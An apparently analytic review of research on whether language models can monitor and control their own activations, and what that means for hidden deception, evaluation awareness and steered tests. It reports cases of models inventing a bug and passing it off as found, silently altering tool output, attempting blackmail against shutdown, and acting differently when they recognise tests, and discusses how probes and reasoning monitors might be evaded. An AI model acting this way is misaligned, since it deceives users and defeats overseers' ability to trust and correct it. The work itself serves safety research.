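Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, brought neurofeedback to language models. They used sentences in which someone describes doing something moral or immoral, and converted each sentence's score into a label, 0 or 1. The prompt showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models many such sentences with their labels, 256 in the longest version described here, and then set one of three tasks:

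| Task | What the model has to do | Who chooses the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Give the label of a new sentence | The researchers |
| Explicit control | Write a sentence whose activations match a given label | The model |
| Implicit control | Shift its activations towards a given label while processing a sentence | The researchers |

All the labels in a prompt came from the same direction, which was either the one that best separated moral from immoral sentences or a principal component. Principal components are directions at right angles to one another, ranked by how much of the variation in the activations each accounts for. Most of those the researchers used had no clear meaning.

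The researchers measured control by Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average scores when the model imitated label 1 and when it imitated label 0, divided by the typical spread of the scores. Explicit control worked best for the morality direction. Control was generally stronger over early principal components, such as the second, than over late ones, such as the 512th. Reporting and implicit control followed similar patterns, but the effects of implicit control were much smaller and close to zero in the early layers. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of what their activations represent.

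The control was also poorly targeted. Labels computed from an early principal component usually shifted that component less than labels computed from other directions. The comparison somewhat favours the other labels, because the researchers counted unintended shifts whether they were positive or negative. Still, one would not expect this result if the models had found the direction behind the labels and were adjusting their position along it.

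### Holding the sentence constant

A model can succeed at explicit control without any access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people, it can write another sentence about helping people, and the words will produce the matching activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* calls this the trivial mechanism. It could also affect implicit control. After reading the examples, the model may be preparing to write a sentence about helping people when the researchers supply a different one, and its activations could reflect the sentence it was about to write.

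*In-Context Neurofeedback* therefore removed the examples. It told the model to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and get as high a score as possible, without saying what the score measured. The score came from a probe that gives the probability p that a sentence has some property, such as positive sentiment. In some sessions the score was 100p, so the model had to shift its activations toward positive sentiment to raise it. In others it was 100 − 100p, so the model had to shift them toward negative sentiment. In a third set the scores were random.

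In the middle layer, p for sentiment rose over the session under all three kinds of score, so a rise alone did not show control. The researchers therefore tested whether p ended higher when the score rewarded it than when the score penalised it. They also asked the model after each turn, outside the main conversation, whether the sentence was positive or negative, and compared those answers in the same way. Making both comparisons for four models, three probes (for sentiment, morality and truth) and five layers gave 120 tests.

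Of these, 45 showed a significant difference in the right direction, which is more than chance would explain, but the successes were unevenly distributed. There were 24 out of a possible 40 for sentiment and only 8 for truth. Qwen3-8B had 19 out of 30, and the larger Qwen3-32B had only 6. Every effect was small, with d below 0.5. The researchers conclude that the models do not reliably control states that an outside reader cannot infer, and that earlier successes may have depended on superficial mechanisms.

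Some of the 45 differences may also have arisen because the models reacted to their scores, without any attempt at control. When p drifts upwards, a model rewarded for a high p reads rising scores, and a model rewarded for a low p reads falling ones. The good news of rising scores could make the activations more positive, and the bad news of falling scores could make them less so. This would help explain why sentiment produced the most successes.

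The failures are not strong evidence that models lack the ability. The task also requires a model to work out what the score measures, and a model that can't do this might still be able to move the score. The experiment also didn't show that Ji-An and colleagues' models relied on the wording of the examples. Showing that would require comparing a model that can access the activations with one that can't.

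### Letting another model write the sentences

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. Bronzi and Fornasiere supervised the work as mentors of the SPAR project. In the paper, the "subject" is the model whose activations produce the score, and the "writer" is the model that writes the sentences. They can be the same model or different ones.

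They consider three explanations for a score that moves as instructed. The writer may learn from the conversation which sentences score well. The subject, when it is also the writer, may choose sentences by drawing on its own activations. Or the subject may change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | The subject writes | Another model writes | The sentence is fixed |
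|---|---|---|---|
| The writer learns from the conversation | The score moves | The score moves as much, if the writer is as good at the task | No effect |
| The subject chooses sentences using its activations | The score moves more than an equally good outside writer could move it | No effect | No effect |
| The subject changes how it processes sentences | The score moves | The score moves, even with a poor writer | The score moves |

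The researchers used 42 measurements to make the scores hard to guess from the text. Six were probes for sentiment, morality and truth. Twelve were directions chosen from the principal components, and another twelve came from the part of the activations that a separate language model could not reconstruct from the words. The last twelve measured features of the activations' path from token to token, such as how sharply it turns. The researchers scaled every score so that ordinary sentences had a median of 50 and all but the most extreme 2% fell within a range of 100 points.

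In the first experiment, each of five models wrote for all five, including itself, in sessions of 20 turns. The instructions were to get the highest or the lowest possible score. In one session where Qwen3.5-27B was trying to raise its own score, the opening sentence, about subcontractors, scored 61. Its next sentence, about an ancient library, scored 78, but the one after, about a mysterious artefact, scored 21.

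Scores can drift as a conversation gets longer, so the researchers compared every session with one that displayed random scores. By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its scores by 24 points in the instructed direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The other three models moved theirs by at most one point in either direction.

To find out whether access to its activations had helped a model, the researchers estimated how far an outside writer of the same skill would have moved its scores. From the 20 pairings of different models, they fitted

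effect of writer W on subject S ≈ m + a_W + b_S

where m is the average effect, a_W is how good the writer is at the task and b_S is how easily the subject's scores move. They then applied the formula to each model writing for itself. Choosing sentences by access to one's activations should produce a larger effect than the formula predicts, and no model's effect was significantly larger. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B moved other models' scores by about as much as their own.

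This is good evidence that most of the movement came from learning which sentences score well, even though the researchers had designed the scores to make this difficult. It is also supported by the results for the poor writers, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Olmo3.1-32B. When either of them wrote the sentences, no model's scores moved, even when the subject was Gemma-4-31B or Qwen3.5-27B. If Gemma and Qwen had been strongly changing how they processed sentences, their scores should have moved whichever model wrote the sentences.

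### What remains when the text cannot change

The second experiment tested for a weaker effect of this kind. The researchers put the same sentence in the subject's mouth for 30 turns, so the subject wrote nothing at all. They tested ten models on 40 sentences and measured control as

control = (real − random, when told to raise the score) − (real − random, when told to lower it)

where "real" and "random" are the subject's scores in sessions that displayed its true scores or random numbers. Any effect that is the same under both instructions cancels out.

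By the last turn, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. These gaps combine a shift up and a shift down, whereas the 24 and 11 points in the first experiment are shifts in one direction. Qwen3.5-27B therefore moved its scores by about 0.9 points each way with the sentence fixed, compared with 11 points when it could write.

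The effects in the two Qwen models are small but hard to dismiss. They appeared within a few turns, persisted, and were the same whether or not the instructions explained what the score measured. Gemma-4-31B's effect emerged only in the last turns, and by the end it was visible only when the instructions included the explanation. Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores affect a model differently when it is trying to raise its score than when it is trying to lower it. That could create a gap between the two conditions even if the model can't control its internal state.

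The researchers also don't know how the scores influence the activations. A model told to raise its score may attend more to the earlier turns that scored highest. Attention would then copy some of what was distinctive about those turns into the current one, raising the score. A model that worked this way would be using its earlier activations, which someone reading only the text couldn't do. But it wouldn't need to represent them as its own states, just as it doesn't need to when it carries a name forward from an earlier sentence.

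### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

Models do much better when the instruction names the state. In Lindsey's copying experiment, he told models to think or not to think about aquariums, and all the Claude models represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them. The difference was usually larger in the older and less capable models. It typically appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation had faded to its usual level by the last layer, where it could no longer affect the next word, but in the Claude 3 models some of it remained.

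Lindsey got very similar results when, instead of instructing Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums, he told it that it would be rewarded if it did. The effect was much weaker or absent when he told the model only that aquariums exist, or that the user often thinks about them. So the model responds to what it is asked to do, not just to positive or negative wording around the word "aquariums".

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, extended the experiment to 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion weights. For each of ten concepts, they measured how far the activations lay along the concept's direction while the model copied each of 50 sentences. They then calculated

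d′ = (average with the instruction − average without it) / spread across sentences without it

A d′ of 1 means the instruction moves the concept by as much as it typically varies between sentences. Gemma 3 27B showed the same basic pattern as the Claude models, with a d′ of 6.08 when told to think about the concept. Values across the models ranged from below 1 to about 16.

Most models could also adjust how strongly they represented a concept. When told to think about something "at intensity 3 out of 4", for example, they tended to represent it more strongly than at 2 and less strongly than at 4. Models controlled timing less precisely, but could to some extent confine a concept to part of the sentence, most reliably to the end. None could confine it to a particular layer.

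This kind of control doesn't seem to use much of a model's capacity. In another test, Gemma 3 27B was told to think about an unrelated concept while factorising polynomials. At every level of difficulty, it was as accurate as it was without the instruction. It still represented the concept, though less distinctly on harder problems.

### Lowering a concept

Models are much worse at lowering a concept's level than at raising it. Kowalski and colleagues found that most models, when told not to think about a concept, only brought it back to about the level it would have had if nobody had mentioned it. Gemma-4-31B achieved the largest reduction, 1.45 on the same scale, and no other model exceeded 0.56.

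Even a return to the usual level depends partly on the measurement. The position of an activation r along a concept's direction v is

projection = |r| · cos(r, v)

so it depends on the length of the activation as well as on how closely it lines up with the concept. When Gemma 3 27B followed the instruction not to think about something, its activations in the later layers still lined up with the concept more than usual. They were also shorter, which brought the projection back down. Lindsey used the cosine alone, and this may be part of the reason why he found traces of the forbidden concept in most Claude models.

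The Jacobian lens shows similar traces. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when a prompt told Claude models to think about a concept while copying a text, the concept appeared in their J-space in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. It almost never appeared when they copied the text without further instructions. When the prompt told them to ignore the concept, it appeared less often than when they were told to think about it, but still more often than with no instruction. People have the same difficulty when someone tells them not to think of a white bear.

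The wording of these instructions also matters. "Don't think about X" suppressed the concept less than "ignore X" did. Mentioning a concept could raise it almost as much as telling the model to focus on it. Lindsey found that mere mentions had much less effect, but he measured the difference between positive and negative versions of a sentence, which would miss a rise that both versions share.

### Following an instruction that names the state

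A model has to represent aquariums to read an instruction about them. When it then copies a sentence, attention can carry that representation forward to each new token. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads do this fairly indiscriminately, and that the instruction to think about the word marks it as worth attending to. Models need such a mechanism anyway, because people often ask them to write about a topic. On this account, a model asked to think about aquariums uses the same mechanism it would use to write about them, but leaves the word out of its output because it was asked to copy the sentence.

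Lindsey concedes that in his experiment, as in the one by Ji-An and colleagues, the activations might be a by-product of preparing to write about the concept. He tried to reduce this risk by telling the models to write nothing except the sentence. Kowalski and colleagues found the concept most strongly represented at punctuation and at words such as "the". They suggest that the model has spare capacity there because these tokens carry little information of their own. But the pattern is also compatible with Lindsey's worry, since a noun such as "bread" could come after "the", and the model may be most ready to say the word at that point.

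Some of the J-space results show that an instruction can start a hidden computation as well as keep a named word active. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while it copied a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither number appears in the prompt, so the model had done the sum silently while copying. This doesn't show that the model monitors the computation, because doing a sum silently requires no more self-knowledge than doing it on paper.

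Adjusting the strength of a concept doesn't require monitoring either. A heater gives out more heat at a higher setting without measuring the room's temperature. A thermostat measures the temperature and turns the heating up when the room gets colder. The copying experiments show that models have something like the heater's settings. To act on a state it has identified, a model would need something more like the thermostat.

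### How strong the control is

Models' control over named concepts is therefore strong in one direction, coarse in timing and probably a form of instruction-following. Their control over unnamed states is weak, and researchers have found it consistently in only a few models.

The two abilities don't seem to go together. Kowalski and colleagues combined their measurements into an overall score between 0 and 1, on which Llama 3.1 8B came first with 0.538. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, both of which moved their neurofeedback scores with the sentence fixed, came near the bottom with 0.249 and 0.136. Olmo3.1-32B came sixth with 0.402, but showed no control in the neurofeedback experiment.

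Raising a concept also seems to be a separate ability from detecting one. Gemma-4-31B did best on the gated tasks, yet its d′ for raising a concept was only 1.38. Olmo3.1-32B, which could not tell the target emotion from the distractors, had a d′ of 8.71. The two abilities also develop at different times. The Olmo models had nearly all of their overall control score by the end of pretraining, but the ability to detect injected thoughts appeared only in later training. Both comparisons are rough because they cover few models and the studies used different concepts.

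Newer models often score lower than older ones from the same family, which is puzzling if control comes from following instructions. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that control may have moved into forms that their method misses, such as the J-space. But when they applied the Jacobian lens to 13 of the models, they had the most trouble finding the concept in the Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS 20B, which have some of the lowest overall scores. If control had moved into the J-space in those models, one would expect the lens to find the concept there.

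An experiment could test directly whether a model regulates its state like a thermostat by disturbing the state while the model is holding it. Researchers could tell a model to think about bread at intensity 2 out of 4 while it copies a long passage, then inject more of the bread vector halfway through. If the model only sets the state without monitoring it, the injection should add to the representation for as long as it lasts. If the model monitors the state, it should reduce its own contribution until the total is back at the requested level, and increase it when researchers subtract some of the vector. Injecting random vectors of the same size would show whether the correction is specific to bread or the model's layers dampen any disturbance.

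## What follows for deception and for tests that use steering

The SPAR team designed the gated tasks out of concern that a model that is deceiving someone might detect an internal "deception" state and adjust its output to avoid suspicion. The doubling task has the same structure, but the internal state is anger and the adjusted output is a doubled sum. If a model could do this with its own deception, a person reading its replies, and even its written reasoning, might see nothing wrong.

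The gated tasks also matter for tests that use steering. A model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use, so evaluators sometimes steer it towards treating the test as real. This works only if the model doesn't notice the steering and react to it.

### What the argument about deception needs

For a model to conceal its deception in the way the SPAR team describe, four things have to happen.

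| What has to happen | What the gated tasks show |
|---|---|
| A deceptive state arises in the model's own processing | Nothing, because the experimenters plant the state |
| The model identifies the state | Two models respond to some named emotions, though perhaps not as states of their own |
| The model has a reason to hide it | Nothing, because the instruction tells the model what to do |
| The model changes its output without visible reasoning | Gemma-4-31B does this in both tasks and Qwen3-32B in one |

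All the evidence on identification comes from emotions. The team's pool of 62 concepts includes "honesty" and "truth" but not deception, and the gated tasks used neither. Gemma-4-31B did much worse with fear and disgust than with anger, so we can't assume it would detect deception. Deception may also be harder to represent as a single pattern, because whether a statement is deceptive depends on how it relates to what the speaker believes, while anger can be explicit in the message itself.

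The evidence on silent action is better, because the models changed their answers without writing out any reasoning. Monitoring written reasoning is already becoming less reliable in some models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor.

### Concealment without self-knowledge

A model may be able to conceal deception without higher-order computation. If some pattern is active whenever the model deceives, and training rewards replies that look innocent, training could strengthen a direct connection from the pattern to those replies. The model would then hide its deception without representing that it was deceiving anyone, much as people can learn to smile when they are nervous without thinking about their nerves. The SPAR team guesses that training for politeness teaches a model to hide anger, which could happen in the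 same way.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show that training can create a silent link of this kind, though the response in their case was harmless. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a trait they want to study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional company whose models add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. Further training removed most of the remarks about tests from the model's reasoning.

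The researchers then told the model that it was one of the fictional company's models. It wrote § in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of its replies to messages from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. When they added to the prompt that this was not an evaluation, both rates fell below 1%.

The link between a test and § is arbitrary, like the link between anger and doubling a sum. The model seems to rely on the form of the question. It wrote § more often on prompts that the original model had described as test questions (rank correlation 0.42, where 1 is perfect), but not on prompts where the original model had suspected the user of testing its behaviour. A rule about the input, such as "write § if the prompt looks like a test question", is enough to explain this.

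Whether a model represents its own deception still affects where it could hide that deception. If concealment relies on a trained association, it should work best in situations like those in training, so unfamiliar tests might expose the deception. A model that could identify its own deception might also hide it in situations its training never covered.

### Signs of deception that nobody planted

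Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6 provide some evidence that deceptive states arise without injection. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes one case in which the model failed to find a bug in a codebase, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The Jacobian lens showed "panic" at the comma where the plan changed and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another case, the model replaced a tool's incorrect output with the correct value without telling the user, and the lens showed "hiding" and "secret".

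It is less clear that the model identified these states as its own deception. A model that invents a bug has to represent the bug as fake, so "fake" may describe the bug rather than the model's conduct. "Hiding" appeared before the tool returned the incorrect output, and the researchers attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. These representations could still trigger a trained habit of concealment.

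The lens can also show such words when a model is doing nothing deceptive. The researchers gave 40 ordinary coding prompts, such as a request for a program to check credit-card numbers, to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. At the start of its replies, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which almost never appeared for a comparison model without this training. The words were already common in lens readings of an earlier version that had only learned from documents about cheating and had not yet practised it. They may therefore reflect a disposition, or just an association with coding, rather than a deception in progress.

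A model can also register a conflict without acting on it. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then wrote the start of a reply that chose the option it had rejected. The lens showed "BUT", which may have been an objection to the reply, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When they started the reply with a factual error instead, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

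All this evidence covers only what the lens can find. The researchers warn that misbehaviour a model has practised enough might not involve the J-space.

### What happened when researchers removed signs of a test

The evidence that a naturally arising state affects behaviour is stronger for evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic uses a scenario to test whether an AI assistant will resort to blackmail. The assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

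Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words from the model's activations. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal. With the directions removed, the model's reasoning described the scenario as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7%, up from none.

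So recognising the test suppressed some misbehaviour. Other factors did too, since the model still refused in most runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever the circumstances. Removing "fake" and "fictional" may also have impaired judgments the model needs outside a test, such as whether an email is genuine.

A similar result for Opus 4.6 has the same ambiguity. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of that model's system card (the developer's safety report), quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. Anthropic suggests that the model may assist with misuse more readily in deployment than the tests indicate. But checking whether a request is a test may also be part of how the model recognises misuse, and the same check might occur in deployment.

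### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found a problem with this when it compared two Claude models, as Donnelly and colleagues report:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified an evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
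| Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newer model was better at recognising tests when asked, but mentioned them less often. This doesn't prove that it had silently recognised them at the time, because the question may have led it to consider the possibility.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the activations of six open-weight models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B, with their replies. In every model, a probe could distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But when another model judged the replies to 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, it found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's scores barely correlated with these judgments. In four of the six models, the highest correlation at any layer was lower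 than the correlation for a random direction.

One explanation is that models recognise tests without saying so. Another is that the probe responds to the style of benchmark questions, while the models draw no conclusion from that style. The second is possible because a probe can find a difference in the activations that the model itself doesn't use.

Researchers can check such tools on the model that writes §, because the sign shows which prompts the model treated as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the sign from activations just before the model began its reasoning. They used linear probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation in plain English. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each method on WildChat, the BBH reasoning problems, and two sets of prompts for studying evaluation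 awareness.

| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Activation oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

None was reliable across all four, and all performed close to chance on Triggers. The BBH scores are also less impressive than they look, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. Since this model responds mainly to obvious signs of a test, subtler recognition may be even harder to detect.

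Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced another method, which translates activations into English and so makes the readings easier to understand. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that the translations showed Claude recognising an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It also says that the translations can contain false claims, so auditors should confirm them by other means.

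*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a 2026 workshop paper, gives causal evidence that a model trained to behave differently in tests can act on its recognition of a test without mentioning it. The researchers fine-tuned a model in this way, then looked for one direction that represents the situation and another that represents the choice of action. Steering along the situation direction made the model act more as it does in tests, without a matching rise in remarks about tests. The researchers also surveyed open-weight models and found that most almost never mentioned being tested.

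### A test is a fact about the situation

Recognising a test is different from recognising one's own deception. Whether an exchange is a test is a fact about the model's situation, and the clues are usually in the text. A model can detect an implausible email and then behave well without using any information about its own internal states. Deception, however, depends on the model's own beliefs and aims, which the prompt doesn't contain.

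Evidence that models are aware of being evaluated, even when they don't say so, is therefore not evidence that they detect their own deception. It is relevant to two of the other requirements. A model that believes it is being watched has a reason to hide misconduct, and the blackmail experiment shows that such a belief can change what a model does.

### The case for steering during tests

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, evaluators would like to see what it does without that recognition. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, propose steering it. They compute a vector from 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whether they say, for example, "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator":

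v = average of [a(deployment prompt) − a(evaluation prompt)]

where a is the activation at the last token. Adding v during a test should make the model treat the test more like ordinary use.

To check this, they trained a model to write Python type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. They also taught it that a particular cue always meant a test. Steering made the model write code as if it were deployed, even when the prompt contained the cue. They had computed the steering vector from the model before this training, so the method may work even when evaluators don't know how later training has changed a model's behaviour in tests.

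Anthropic has used steering for the same purpose on its own models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress evaluation awareness made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios designed to elicit them, an effect that a test without steering would have missed.

### What steering may leave in place or add

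Steering doesn't always stop a model from recognizing a test. When Donnelly and colleagues applied the vector from Hua and colleagues to their own model, the share of answers with § fell from 63.2% to 37.9% on BBH, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced both shares to below 1%, but a model that is trying to pass a test might not believe this. Mowshowitz reports that steering Opus 4.6 also reduced spoken evaluation awareness but may have had little effect on unspoken awareness.

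Steering can also change more than a model's evaluation awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried nine kinds of steering vector on Kimi-K2.5, the open-weight model that showed the most evaluation awareness in its survey. Four copied methods from Anthropic's reports on Claude, and only one of those four, which contrasted fiction with reality, worked on Kimi. That vector changed the model's harmfulness along with its awareness. Another vector could raise or lower awareness, but the model became less harmful either way. If a steered model misbehaves, the vector may therefore have caused the misbehaviour directly rather than by changing the model's awareness.

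Models don't always behave more safely when they believe they are being tested. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed the weights of three reasoning models to make them more or less likely to think they were being tested. When the requests were obviously hypothetical, making the models more aware led them to carry out more harmful requests, perhaps because they saw no real consequences. With realistic requests, the effect differed between models. Qwen3-32B carried out twice as many harmful tasks when it was made less aware, whereas some models became more compliant when they were made more aware. Evaluators therefore can't rely on reducing test awareness to reveal every model's worst behaviour.

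### Whether a model can tell that a test steers it

The SPAR team say their results made them less confident in steering as a way to control models. If a model can detect an injection and change its answer in response, evaluators can't be sure that steering has only the effect they intended.

The dispute about gated tasks matters for tests that use steering. If a model mistakes an injected state for part of its input, as the sceptic argues, adding a vector that represents ordinary use should make a test look like ordinary use, which is what evaluators want. If the model can tell that the state was injected, the same vector is evidence that someone is manipulating it. Ou's experiments favour the first possibility, since models kept treating an injected topic as the user's request even after warnings.

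A model might suspect that it was being tested if it noticed any disturbance in its activations, because ordinary users can't change them. It wouldn't have to identify the injected concept, and models are better at detecting disturbances than at naming concepts. A disturbance would not prove that the model was being tested, because developers also steer models that the public uses, as Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude.

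To undermine a steered test, a model would have to notice the steering without being prompted to look for it, conclude that it was being tested, and behave differently as a result. The evidence that models can do all three is weak. When Lindsey asked models only whether they were experiencing anything unusual, they rarely showed awareness of the injected concept. The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa studied detected at most 8.1% of injections before being trained to detect them, and the training didn't help them resist the injections. Fonseca Rivera and Africa still conclude that evaluators shouldn't assume steering is undetectable, because a model can learn to detect it.

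That is a reasonable warning about future models, but it doesn't invalidate existing steered tests. Developers might unintentionally teach models about steering. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models that had learned how evaluations are designed behaved more safely on benchmarks, even when they didn't mention evaluations. Learning about steered tests might have a similar effect.

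Evaluators could check for some of these problems by repeating a test with random and unrelated vectors of the same size, to see whether any disturbance that large changes the model's behaviour. They could also ask the model, in separate runs at the same steering strength, whether it notices an injection, and compare its answers with those from unsteered runs. Finding the same misbehaviour with steering and with a realistic rewrite of the test would be stronger evidence than either result alone.

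### Using the same ability for oversight

An ability to act on internal states could also help people oversee models. The SPAR team suggest that a model which can judge the strength of an injected concept might learn to flag how strongly a bias is influencing its answer. In a gated task, researchers could also instruct a model to warn the user, or reconsider its answer, if it senses deception.

Like concealment, this use requires the model to identify the state, but developers would tell it to look, so it wouldn't need its own reason to do so. The flag would have to work for states that arise naturally. It would also be least trustworthy in a model that was already trying to deceive, so developers would still need to examine activations from outside.

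Gurnee and colleagues tried a less direct approach, which they call counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 at a random point in each of 10,000 tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection in response, with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to produce the same reflection without being shown the principles. They trained it only on the reflection, not on continuing the task.

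The researchers hoped that a model ready to talk about honesty in a situation would also think about it there unprompted. They ran two tests that didn't ask the model to reflect. In 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and the model had to write a progress report. In 100 short role-plays, the system prompt gave the model a professional role and a hidden instruction to deceive, for example by overstating legal risks to increase fees. Another model scored the replies from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (actively deceptive).

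After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model replied. To see whether these representations mattered, the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Test | Original model | Original, directions removed | Trained model | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
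| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The training made the model much more honest in both tests. Removing the directions reversed most of the improvement in the first test and part of it in the second. This is good evidence that the training works largely by changing what the model represents before it answers.

This result doesn't show that the model detects its own dishonesty. The invented bug was in the transcript that the model read, and the instruction to deceive was in its prompt. The training may have taught it a first-order association between such situations and honesty, like the association that could produce concealment. To test for more than this, researchers could inject a deception vector while the model reads an innocent conversation, and see whether the trained model becomes more candid than the original.

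For many purposes the association would be enough, since users benefit from an honest report however the model comes to write it. But auditors could no longer take words like "honest" in the J-space as a sign of how the model will behave. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises a related concern, that rewarding models for harmless-looking activations would encourage them to satisfy the tool that reads those activations. Counterfactual reflection training doesn't reward activations directly, but it changes what auditors see, so they would need to check the model's behaviour as well.
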